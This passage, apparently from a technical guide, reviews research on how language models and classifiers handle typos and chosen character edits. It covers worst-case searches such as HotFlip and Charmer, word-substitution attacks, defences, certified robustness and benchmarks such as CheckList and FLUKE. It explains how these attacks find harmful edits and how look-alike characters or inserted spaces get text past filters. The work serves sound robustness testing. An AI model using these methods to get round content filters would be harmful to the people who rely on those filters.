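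The same model can look robust to typos in one study and fragile in another. With typos in 10 per cent of the words, Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.8 points on MMLU in Kodavali and Singh's tests and 17.2 points on PIQA in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, but the studies used different tasks, prompts and programs for making typos, so the typo rate alone is a poor predictor of the drop in score.

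### The character between the examples

A character that isn't a typo can also change a model's score. One example is the character that separates worked examples in a prompt, such as a new line, a comma or a hash sign. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 separators while leaving the questions and examples unchanged. The table shows the best and worst scores on MMLU.

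| Model | Best separator | Worst separator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (new line) | 33.7% (&) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) |

Su and colleagues could rank any of their models first by choosing the right separator. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B's scores with the best and worst separators differed by only 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The table also compares extreme scores, such as GPT-4o's 33.0 per cent with a question mark, which was far below its average of 69.3 per cent over all the separators.

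Changing the separator between examples in a prompt tests a model's sensitivity to format. The separator contains none of the question's content and stays the same throughout the test, whereas a typo damages a word the model needs to understand and can differ from question to question. Changing the separator may make it harder for the model to tell where one example ends and the next begins. Su and colleagues found that naming the separator in the prompt improved average scores on all three of their main benchmarks. On a test of common-sense questions, it raised the average for Llama-3.1-70B from 52.2 to 77.8 per cent.

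A tester therefore can't use these results to estimate the effect of a typing error. But they are a good reason to keep the prompt template identical for clean and edited inputs, and to check whether a ranking of models stays the same when the separator changes.

### What the drops imply for a one-letter test

Most of these drops come from prompts with several typos, so they don't measure how often a single edit flips an answer. The clean GSM8K problems in Zhu and colleagues' control averaged 59 tokens, or perhaps 45 words. A typo rate of 10 per cent therefore means four or five typos per problem, and 30 per cent means 13 or 14.

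A rough calculation shows how much smaller the effect of one typo might be. Suppose that each typo independently spoils a share *q* of the correct answers. After *k* typos, the share still correct is

(1 − *q*)*ᵏ*.

In the main results, keyboard slips at the 10 per cent rate reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 68.6 to 55.7 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the original score. With *k* at 4.5, *q* is about 4.5 per cent. It is the same at the 5 per cent rate but rises to about 9 per cent at the 30 per cent rate, so each typo seems to do more damage when there are many. Dividing the drop at a high rate by the number of typos would therefore exaggerate the effect of the first one.

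Even the 4.5 per cent estimate may be too high, since the same calculation for keyboard slips in the prompt-length control gives less than 2 per cent. Gan and colleagues also tested four random edits per question, as a comparison for their attack. On GSM8K, these edits reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43.7 to 39.2 per cent, a loss of between 2 and 3 per cent of the correct answers per edit, but didn't reduce Gemma-7B's. For small models on this benchmark, one random typo might plausibly spoil anywhere from almost none to about 5 per cent of the correct answers. The independence assumption is crude, though, and newer or larger models could differ.

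The flip rate after one typo could also be higher than these figures, because they are based on accuracy, where newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Measuring the flip rate requires a test with one edit per input.

The tester can see how the damage grows from there by adding more typos to the same inputs. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French prompts, uses a similar design. It makes a lightly and a heavily edited version of each question, and the heavy version keeps every edit from the light one. Because the two versions differ only in the added edits, a changed answer is easier to attribute to those edits than it would be if a program drew a fresh set of typos at each rate.

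## Random edits and the worst possible edit

Adding more random typos makes a test harsher, but the test still estimates the average result over all allowed edits. Robust accuracy depends on the most harmful edit.

Write *A*(*x*) for the set of edited versions of an input *x* that the rules allow, *y* for the correct answer and *N* for the number of inputs. Then

average accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ (share of the *x′* in *A*(*x*) for which *f*(*x′*) = *y*)

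robust accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ min **1**[*f*(*x′*) = *y*],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum covers the clean input and everything in *A*(*x*), so an input counts towards robust accuracy only if the model gets every version right. Pruthi and colleagues use the same formula without the clean input. Since a minimum can't exceed an average, robust accuracy is never higher than average accuracy, but it can be far lower.

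### Two models with the same flip rate

Suppose a test has 100 inputs, each with 60 possible letter swaps, and two models answer all 100 correctly before any edit. Model A fails on every swap in 5 inputs and on none in the other 95. Model B fails on 3 of the 60 swaps in every input.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected flip rate with one random swap per input | 5% | 5% |
| Inputs with a failure after ten different random swaps | 5% | 43% |
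| Inputs with a failure after all 60 swaps | 5% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | 95% | 0% |

The 43 per cent comes from the chance that ten different swaps all miss the three harmful ones, which is

(50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.57.

An attacker would need to try 38 swaps to have a 95 per cent chance of breaking a given input to model B. Pruthi and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only a few tries, so robust accuracy can understate how well a service that limits tries would resist attack. Reporting the share of inputs broken after one, ten and all possible edits covers attackers with limited and unlimited tries.

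Two random swaps per input would be enough to distinguish these models. Each of model A's answers survives both swaps or neither, whereas both swaps would break model B's answer on only about one input in 590. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* allows this kind of comparison because it makes several randomly misspelt copies of each problem. A few random edits can't show that an input is safe, though. If ten of them do no harm, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the share of possible edits that are harmful is still about a quarter.

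### Trying every edit on BERT

Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 study remains one of the clearest measurements of the worst single edit. They trained BERT to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, then tried every allowed edit until one changed the label. An edit could swap, drop or add inner letters of a word, or replace one with a letter from a neighbouring key. For two edits, they kept the single edit that left the model least confident, then tried every edit to the remaining words. This shortcut can miss harmful pairs, so the true accuracy under two edits could be lower than the figures here.

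| Allowed edits | Accuracy under one chosen edit | Accuracy under two |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 64.1% | 47.4% |
| Drop | 59.2% | 39.9% |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| Add | 46.2% | 26.4% |
| Any of the four | 45.8% | 24.6% |

BERT classified 90.3 per cent of the unedited reviews correctly. One chosen edit of any kind made it misclassify about 49 per cent of those, which left its accuracy below the roughly 50 per cent that guessing would give. The researchers also asked people to judge 50 edited reviews that the model had misclassified. The sentiment was intact in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews, so nearly all of these failures were real mistakes by the model.

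The harm increased with the number of possible edits. "Beautiful" allows six swaps of inner letters and seven drops, but about 200 additions, and additions alone did almost as much damage as all four kinds of edit together. The number of distinct options also depends on how the model reads text. A word-level model could not distinguish most misspellings from one another, so it lost only 26 per cent of its correct answers, with accuracy falling from 79.2 to 58.6 per cent. A character-level model lost 54 per cent, falling from 70.3 to 32.6 per cent accuracy.

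### Why random practice didn't help

Pruthi and colleagues tried to protect BERT by training it on typos. They doubled its training set by adding a copy with one random edit per review, but accuracy under the worst edit fell to 41.0 per cent. The training helped slightly against swaps, drops and neighbouring keys but made the model more vulnerable to added letters. Training on edits that had fooled the model raised the figure only to 47.0 per cent. The researchers found that both models had learned their training examples well but failed under attacks on new words.

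Putting a word-recognition step in front of the classifier worked much better. This step used a small separate network to guess the intended words from the misspelt sentence. The network represented each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters didn't change the representation. For words the network didn't recognise, the researchers tried leaving them unchanged, passing them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and replacing them with a neutral word such as "a".

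| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst edit | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | | |
| Training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% | | |
| Training on edits that fooled the model | 89.6% | 47.0% | | |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 11.2% | |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 10.2% | 30.3% |
| Recogniser with a second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 6.9% | 14.7% |
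| Recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 10.6% | 11.3% |

The recogniser with the fewest errors did not give the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity, which describes how much control a misspelling gives the attacker over what the classifier receives. They picked a random word in each sentence, made every allowed misspelling of it, and counted the different versions that reached the classifier:

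sensitivity = average of (number of different versions / number of misspellings).

Suppose a word has 100 possible misspellings. The recogniser corrects 95, mistakes two for two other words and doesn't recognise the remaining three. If it leaves those three unchanged, the classifier can receive six different versions of the sentence, so the sensitivity is 6 per cent. If it replaces all three with "a", the classifier can receive only four, and the sensitivity falls to 4 per cent. The recogniser makes the same mistakes either way, but the attacker has fewer sentences to try with the second method.

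The protection also depended on the attacker following Pruthi and colleagues' rules. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the recogniser with Charmer, an attack that could make up to ten edits to a review. Under the original rules, Charmer made the protected BERT misclassify 70 per cent of the reviews it had first classified correctly. The success rate rose to 99 per cent when the attack could also edit the first letter of a word, and to 100 per cent when all the rules were dropped.

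Without the rules, successful attacks needed an average of 1.28 edits. Since each needed at least one, at least 72 per cent of them succeeded with a single edit. The rules are a sensible way to keep each word readable, but a spammer can also put a space or punctuation mark inside a word. A robust accuracy of 75 per cent therefore means little unless the report also lists the allowed edits.

### Finding a harmful letter without trying them all

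Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip in 2018 for a classifier that reads one character at a time. It estimates the effect of every possible letter replacement at once. The classifier stores each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character, so replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 from the "d" slot to the "P" slot.

The gradient gives a number for every slot, which approximates how much the model's error would grow if the value in that slot increased slightly. For a replacement of letter *a* with letter *b* at one position,

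estimated rise in error = (gradient in slot *b*) − (gradient in slot *a*).

If the gradient at the last letter of "mood" were 1.1 for "P" and −0.2 for "d", the estimated rise from changing "d" to "P" would be 1.3. The program calculates this difference for every letter at every position and picks the largest. This takes one run of the model and one backward pass to compute the gradient, instead of a separate run for each possible edit.

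The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the error grows in a straight line, but replacing a letter is a large jump. The program therefore has to run the model on the edited text to see whether the edit worked. To combine several edits, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising versions at each step. On news items, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90 per cent confidence in more than nine cases out of ten. But even with a lower confidence requirement, it changed an average of 4.18 per cent of the characters, or about nine letters in an item of 220. The results therefore give little indication of how often changing one chosen letter is enough to cause a wrong answer.

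This shortcut doesn't work directly on models that read subwords, because a new letter can change how the tokeniser splits the word. Charmer tries edits on these models instead. It puts a space at every possible position in turn, keeps the 20 positions where this does the most damage, and then tries every character at each of them. It needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients.

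Neither method can prove that a model is safe. Finding a harmful edit shows that the input is not robust, but a partial search may miss one. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

### When a tester can afford to try everything

Trying every edit gives the exact answer. The number of possible single-character edits is manageable for a short text, such as one with 100 characters and an alphabet of 27 symbols (the 26 letters and the space).

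| Edit | Calculation | Different results |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | 100 × 26 | 2,600 |
| Add a character | 101 × 26 + 1 | 2,627 |
| Drop a character | at most 100 | 100 |
| Total | | about 5,300 |

The count for additions allows for duplicates, since adding an "o" before or after the first "o" in "mood" gives the same string. Swaps of neighbouring letters would add up to 99 more. With two edits, the total rises to roughly 14 million, because almost any edit can combine with almost any other.

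Trying every possible single-character edit on 200 such texts takes about 1.06 million runs. A small classifier that processes 1,000 texts a second would finish in under 18 minutes. A chatbot that takes a second per answer would need about 12 days if it handled one prompt at a time. Limiting the test to 60 inner-letter swaps per text would reduce it to 12,000 runs, which would take the chatbot a little over three hours. The search can also stop at the first failure for each text, so a brittle model is quicker to test than a robust one.

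The time needed to test every possible edit rises quickly with text length and alphabet size. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) tried every single-character edit on small classifiers, with up to 85,686 edited versions of one news item. On a powerful graphics processor, this took 15 to 29 seconds per news item on average, and 16 to 20 minutes per article in a fake news collection. An earlier study allowed only neighbouring-key replacements, which left at most 722 versions of a news item to check.

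An exhaustive search on a language model can also count chance errors as failures, because answers can change without any edit. Suppose a correct answer has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong on any run. Then 60 harmless edits would produce at least one apparent failure for about 45 per cent of inputs, and 5,300 would produce about 53 per input. In practice, chance errors are concentrated in questions where the model is unsure, so they would affect fewer inputs. The tester should still rerun every edit that seems to break an answer, and run the clean prompt as many times as the edited ones for comparison. A single rerun is enough of a control for a flip rate, but not for a worst-case search, where one bad result in 60 counts as a failure.

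### Proving that no edit works

A certificate is a proof that no edit within a given distance can change a model's answer to a particular input. Verified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because the method may fail to find a proof even when no such edit would change the answer.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher's method, LipsLev, works by limiting how much one edit can change the classifier's scores. The classifier gives each topic a score and picks the highest. Its margin is the gap between the highest score and the next. If one edit can change the margin by at most *G*, a bound known as a Lipschitz constant, then

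certified distance = margin / *G*, rounded down.

With a margin of 2.5 and a *G* of 1, two edits can reduce the margin by at most 2, leaving at least 0.5, so the answer can't change. Three edits might change it. To find *G*, the method calculates the largest change each layer of the network can pass on and multiplies these limits. During training, it divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps *G* at 1 or below. After training, certifying an input takes a single run of the model.

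The table shows results for their most accurate classifier on AG-News, a collection of news items in four topics. The distances are Levenshtein distances, so swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two edits.

| Measurement | One edit | Two edits | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the Charmer attack (upper limit) | 62.20% | 46.47% | 7.3 seconds |
| Accuracy after trying every edit (exact) | 62.07% | too slow to run | 29 seconds |
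| Verified accuracy with LipsLev (lower limit) | 38.80% | 13.93% | 0.01 seconds |

Clean accuracy was 74.80 per cent. For one edit, the attack came very close to the exact result, while the certificate failed to cover about 23 per cent of the texts, although they were safe. For two edits, the true robust accuracy could be between 13.93 and 46.47 per cent. Longer texts were easier to certify even though they allow more edits, presumably because each character has less influence on the answer.

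The guarantee comes with much lower ordinary accuracy. On film reviews, a version of the classifier trained without the limit on *G* got 87.2 per cent right, but the method could certify none of its answers. With the limit, the classifier got 66.6 per cent right and had a verified accuracy of 7.2 per cent. Another version, trained with a strong penalty on *G*, had a verified accuracy of 55.7 per cent, but it was almost useless, because always giving the same label would have scored just as well.

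LipsLev covers only small convolutional networks, which read text through a sliding window of characters. According to the LipsLev paper, the method doesn't extend to transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models, partly because tokenisers group characters in ways the calculation can't handle. Standard transformers also have no upper limit on how much they can amplify a small change in their input.

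### Certificates that hold with high probability

Another type of certificate covers the result of a vote among a classifier's outputs, without relying on how the classifier works internally. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes many copies of an input, deletes random parts of each, classifies the shortened copies and chooses the most common label. An edit can change a copy's label only if the edited part survives the deletion, so a few edits can't overturn a large majority. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends the method from two labels to any number and applies it to ordinary text.

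CERT-ED deletes whole words. If each word has a probability *p* of deletion, all traces of *r* word edits disappear from a share *pʳ* of the copies. The vote is therefore safe for up to

*r* = log*ₚ*[1 − (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2], rounded down,

where *v*₁ is the winning label's share of the vote and *v*₂ the runner-up's. With a 90 per cent deletion rate and a vote of 95 to 5 per cent, *r* is 5. Five word edits could affect at most 41 per cent of the copies, so the winner would keep at least 54 per cent.

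The method can only estimate the vote from a sample, so the certificate is probabilistic. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the safe distance, at 95 per cent confidence. One certified answer therefore takes about as many runs as trying all 5,300 single edits of a 100-character text, but it can cover far more edits. On malware detection, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91 per cent against changes of up to 128 bytes, using on the order of 1,000 runs per file. Checking the same changes one by one would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

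On AG-News, CERT-ED with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, had a clean accuracy of 93.33 per cent and a median certified distance of two words. This isn't comparable with LipsLev's two characters, because one word edit can change every letter of a word. A certified distance of one word therefore covers any misspelling within a single word. Adding a space, as in "arr ived", takes two word edits because it changes one word and creates another.

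CERT-ED works with much more accurate classifiers than LipsLev does, but its guarantee applies only to the vote, so a developer who deploys the underlying classifier on its own has no guarantee. LipsLev's certificate applies to the classifier itself and has no sampling error.

### Training on the most harmful edit

Other studies suggest that training on harmful edits can work better than Pruthi and colleagues found. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier in several ways and attacked each version with HotFlip. The attack succeeded on 98.2 per cent of inputs after ordinary training, 95.6 per cent after training on letter changes found by random trial, and 69.3 per cent after training on changes chosen with gradients. Training on the gradient-chosen changes also slightly lowered the error rate on clean text.

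Results from Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues apply more directly to single edits. They trained BERT on film reviews with one edit chosen by Charmer and updated as the model learned. The success rate of attacks using one chosen edit fell from 64.0 to 20.3 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell, from 92.4 to 87.2 per cent. By rough calculation, robust accuracy rose from 33 to 69 per cent. The training did nothing against attacks that replace whole words. Pruthi and colleagues' training helped much less, but the two studies used different training methods and allowed different edits, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

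*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) describes a more recent method, SDBN-h, for training models that have to learn a task from few examples. For each training example, the program picks one kind of single-character edit, such as dropping a letter or replacing it with a Cyrillic lookalike, and tries it at each position in the text. It then uses the gradient from the clean text to estimate which edited version would increase the model's error most, and trains the model on that version.

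The researchers tested the method on classifying how two words are related, using 1,000 training examples and DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | SDBN-h |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| One letter dropped | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| Two letters swapped | 56.8% | 62.8% |
| One letter doubled | 68.5% | 72.5% |

The gains are useful, but they were measured on text with character noise, not by searching for the worst edit of each input. The method could have made harmful edits rarer without removing them all, and an attacker who tried enough edits would then still succeed. The comparison also doesn't include training on random letter edits, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the edits. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the text helped much less, with 57.2 per cent on swapped letters.

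### Worst-edit results for language models

The newest language models tested in published searches for the worst character edits seem to be from 2023 and early 2024. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues used a faster version of Charmer to test Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chatbot from 2023, on three classification tasks.

| Task | Attack success rate | Average edits |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 95.5% | 2.55 |
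| Whether a sentence answers a question | 93.5% | 2.40 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 97.1% | 1.68 |

On the last task, successful attacks needed an average of 1.68 edits, so at least 32 per cent of them needed only one. The model was much larger than BERT but was still vulnerable to chosen typos. Gan and colleagues' results with chosen edits to mathematics problems support the same conclusion.

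Research on newer models, including Zhu and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.4, has mostly measured average harm. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* applies fixed types of noise as controlled probes, which it contrasts with earlier work on designing attacks. It therefore seems unknown how often a single chosen letter would change a current frontier model's answer, and the results for Llama 2 are too old to settle the question.

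A tester can measure part of a model's vulnerability to the worst possible edit without gradients or output probabilities. Trying every inner-letter swap in 50 short questions, with about 60 swaps each, takes about 3,000 runs, plus the same number of clean runs as a control. A swap is harmful if it still gives a wrong answer when repeated and the clean question doesn't. The share of questions with at least one harmful swap measures how vulnerable the model is to an attacker who can only swap letters. An attacker who can also add letters has many more options, so the model could be much more vulnerable to them.

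## What established adversarial benchmarks test that one typo does not

Choosing the most harmful letter to change makes a typo test harder, but the test still covers only spelling. Models also have to handle negation, synonyms, rewording and misleading text, and a low flip rate after typos doesn't show whether they can.

### Letter swaps and negation in CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same five sentiment classifiers. Three were commercial services, tested in November 2019, and the other two were BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews.

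| Model | Failures after one letter swap | Failures with a negation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Google | 10.2% | 90.4% |
| Amazon | 10.4% | 100.0% |
| BERT | 5.2% | 84.8% |
| RoBERTa | 3.8% | 7.2% |

The swap test used tweets to airlines. The negation test used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where either "positive" or "neutral" was a correct answer.

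The negation results could not have been predicted from the swap results, because a model can pass one test for the same reason that it fails the other. For example, a classifier that relies only on favourable and unfavourable words labels the sentence about the plane negative because of "awful". Changing "plane" to "palne" leaves the label negative, so the classifier passes the swap test. It fails the negation test because the correct label isn't negative. A swap test only checks whether the label changes, so even a flip rate of zero can't rule out a classifier like this.

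The models' ranking on swaps was also a poor guide to their results on negation. BERT and RoBERTa were 1.4 points apart on swaps but 77.6 points apart on negation. Microsoft's service failed about half as often as Google's on swaps, yet got every negated sentence wrong. Five models are too few to show whether the two weaknesses usually occur together, but they show that a model can have one without much of the other.

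The swap figures may be slightly lower than ordinary flip rates because Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1.

Measuring clean accuracy as well would not have exposed the problem. About 18 per cent of the film-review sentences in the standard validation set contain some form of negation, and BERT classified 91.5 per cent of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9 per cent. Many of these sentences presumably contain other clues to the sentiment. The CheckList sentences lacked such clues, so a model had to handle the negation correctly to get the answer right.

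### What the broader tests change

Word-substitution attacks look for a synonym that changes a model's answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by their importance to the classifier, then replaces them with synonyms one at a time until the label changes. For example, it changed BERT's label from positive to negative by replacing "Great character interaction" with "Gargantuan character interaction". Both versions are correctly spelled, so a spell checker would not catch the change.

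These attacks run the model many more times than a random-typo test does. Against BERT on film-review sentences, TextFooler averaged 77 runs per sentence. GeneticAttack repeatedly alters and recombines the most promising versions of a sentence. Under the same limits on word replacement, it took about 3,226 runs and raised the success rate only from 91.1 to 95.0 per cent.

A paraphrase test changes the wording of a whole sentence. Some researchers generate paraphrases with translation systems, while others use fixed rules. Ribeiro and colleagues used a rule to test models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The rule turned "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" into "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?" BERT failed to match such pairs in 69.0 per cent of cases and RoBERTa in 25.0 per cent. Swapping letters in one question changed BERT's answer in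 only 18.2 per cent of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0 per cent.

Results for one kind of paraphrase don't carry over to another either. "Does Anna love Benjamin?" means the same as "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", but BERT got 65.8 per cent of such pairs wrong and RoBERTa got 98.6 per cent wrong.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested reading comprehension by adding misleading sentences to passages. For example, if the question is when a bridge opened and the passage says 1932, the added sentence could say that a nearby tunnel opened in 1957. The original passage, including the right answer, is unchanged, but a model that looks for any sentence about an opening may answer 1957. The added sentence has to be misleading, not just irrelevant. When Ribeiro and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, a large BERT model changed 9.8 per cent of its answers, slightly fewer than the 11.6 per cent it changed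 after a letter swap in the question.

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran newer models on two versions of Jia and Liang's test. The best scores were 84.1 and 85.0 out of 100, nine or ten points below the same models' scores on ordinary questions. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

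In Adversarial NLI, people rather than a program look for weaknesses by writing natural language inference examples to fool a model. For instance, a writer might start from the premise "The museum opened in 1970 and has closed only once, for repairs in 1998" and add the hypothesis "The museum was open throughout the 1980s." The premise implies the hypothesis, but a model has to combine the dates to infer it.

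Gupta and colleagues' best accuracies on the collection's three rounds were 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6 per cent, from models that got about 92 per cent on ordinary inference questions. Guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33 per cent. A single-letter edit could not test the reasoning that these examples require.

### Mixtures of attacks

AdvGLUE, released in 2021, combines several kinds of attack in one fixed, human-checked collection, so it can expose weaknesses that a single type of attack misses. But Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, group AdvGLUE with Adversarial NLI as fixed collections that measure only a limited number of abilities. Their own software, RobTest, instead generates new examples for each model, using eight kinds of change.

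| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Typo | "sweet and" becomes "swet adn" |
| Look-alike characters | "smart" becomes "ŝmârt" |
| Similar sound | "watch" becomes "wotch" |
| Synonym | "playful" becomes "naughty" |
| Word that fits the context | "comedy" becomes "teleplay" |
| Word ending | "watch" becomes "watched" |
| Sentence structure | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." |
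| Added distraction | "True is not False." at the end |

Some of these examples show how hard it is to make fair changes automatically. "Naughty" doesn't mean the same as "playful", and the restructured sentence is ungrammatical.

Generating new examples also takes a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 versions of each of 1,000 texts at every strength of change. Testing one kind of change at one strength therefore takes at least 100,000 runs, while a test with one random typo per text takes 1,000 runs on edited texts.

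### Misspellings that defeat a spell checker

Single-character tests swap, drop, add or replace a letter, but people also alter spelling in other ways. A person trying to get an insult past a filter may spell words as they sound or use look-alike characters. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tested ten kinds of distortion. The sentence "A man is driving a car" became "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar" when spelled by sound and "A mn is drvng a cr" without most of its vowels. Other versions left out spaces or replaced letters with look-alikes.

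The researchers applied these distortions to 400 sentences and tried to recover the originals with an ordinary spell checker and with Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser. Both did poorly. The spell checker relies on edit distance and word frequency, but "dreyvinn" is three edits from "driving", so other words can be as close or closer. Pruthi and colleagues had trained their recogniser on swapped, dropped and added letters and on keyboard slips. It corrected shuffled inner letters well, which resemble its training examples, but not most of the other distortions.

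Keller and colleagues' method lists dictionary words that resemble each misspelling, then uses BERT to judge which fit the rest of the sentence. For most distortions, the share of sentences it restored perfectly was 15 to 35 percentage points higher than for the other two tools. With extra rules for the known distortions, such as a lower penalty for missing vowels, it matched the average performance of 27 crowd workers, although the workers did better on sentences spelled by sound.

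Context can also lead to a fluent but wrong correction. Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser returned the distorted sentence "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass." almost unchanged. BERT-Defense produced "two large dogs rolling in the grass", but the dogs in the original sentence were running.

These results come from restoring sentences, which is harder than classifying them because a classifier may get the label right without recognising every word. The distortions also affected several words at once. Even so, the results show that a system with a spell checker can do well on a single-letter test and still be easy to fool with spellings that people can read.

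### Spelling and negation up to GPT-5

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares spelling changes with 16 other kinds of change, including negation, passive sentences, casual style and Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. The spelling changes add, drop or swap letters. The paper tests eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, on six tasks, with about 100 altered examples for each kind of change in each task.

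The table shows how often an answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. The averages cover eight models for the first four tasks and five language models for the last two. For named entities, the figure is the average change in each sentence's score.

| Task | Spelling, average | Negation, average | Spelling, GPT-5 | Negation, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding named entities | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
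| Working out who a pronoun refers to | 5.5% | 24.4% | 7.1% | 22.4% |
| Finding contradictions in a dialogue | 4.5% | 30.0% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Film-review sentiment | 2.1% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| School mathematics | 0.8% | 12.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Following instructions | 5.8% | 23.2% | 6.2% | 23.0% |

On film reviews, negation changed whether GPT-5's answer was right in about one case in six, though the model would appear flawless on a spelling test. With 100 examples per test, the smaller gaps are uncertain. GPT-5's rates of 1 and 7 per cent in mathematics, for instance, have overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-5 also ran at a temperature of 1, so some of its changes may be random variation that would also appear if the clean inputs were rerun.

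Negation can change the right answer, so Otmakhova and colleagues had to relabel the altered examples. In one mathematics problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity, the school's sports teams. The question is how many students are not on varsity, and the answer is 17. The researchers inserted "not", so that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on varsity, and the correct answer became 7. A model that still answers 17 may have memorized the original problem.

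This relabelling also detects models that never change their answer. According to the crowd workers, negation reversed the sentiment of about 53 per cent of the film-review sentences. A classifier that always replied "positive" would show no change on the spelling test but would miss all of these reversals on the negation test.

Larger models improved much more on typos than on negation. On the mathematics problems, typos affected 10 per cent of answers from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 2 per cent from the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Negation affected 22, 17 and 18 per cent respectively. A developer who tested only typos could therefore conclude that a larger model was no longer brittle, even though most of its sensitivity to negation remained.

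When the researchers warned GPT-5 what kind of change the text contained, its results improved on some tasks and got worse on others. On instruction following, it sometimes treated the warning as part of the instructions.

The kind of change that affects models most depends on the task, so testing only one kind would miss some weaknesses. When models had to find named entities, negation had little effect, while replacing names and places with ones from underrepresented regions had the largest effect, at 25.8 per cent on average. Turning active sentences into passive ones affected 26.2 per cent of the pronoun answers but only 2.6 per cent of the mathematics answers.

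Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that models are generally less robust to natural changes, such as a different style, than to corrupted text. But a typo usually affects one word, while a rewrite in casual English or Singlish may affect most of the sentence. So the results show that the rewrites expose more failures per example, but not that changing a word naturally does more harm than misspelling it.

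### When an attack changes the right answer

A broader test is useful only if the expected answer is still correct after the change. Morris and colleagues found that after word substitution, it often was not. In one film review, TextFooler changed "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's switch from positive to negative was counted as a success, though a careful human reader might well have switched too.

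Morris and colleagues asked people whether the altered texts kept their meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the minimum of 4 they suggest. A grammar checker found that 50 per cent of TextFooler's texts and 32 per cent of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It allowed a substitution only if the two words were very similar in meaning, the whole sentence stayed very similar, and the grammar checker found no new errors. They set the similarity limits by asking people which changes preserved the meaning. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT.

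| Texts | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Inference questions (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference questions (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

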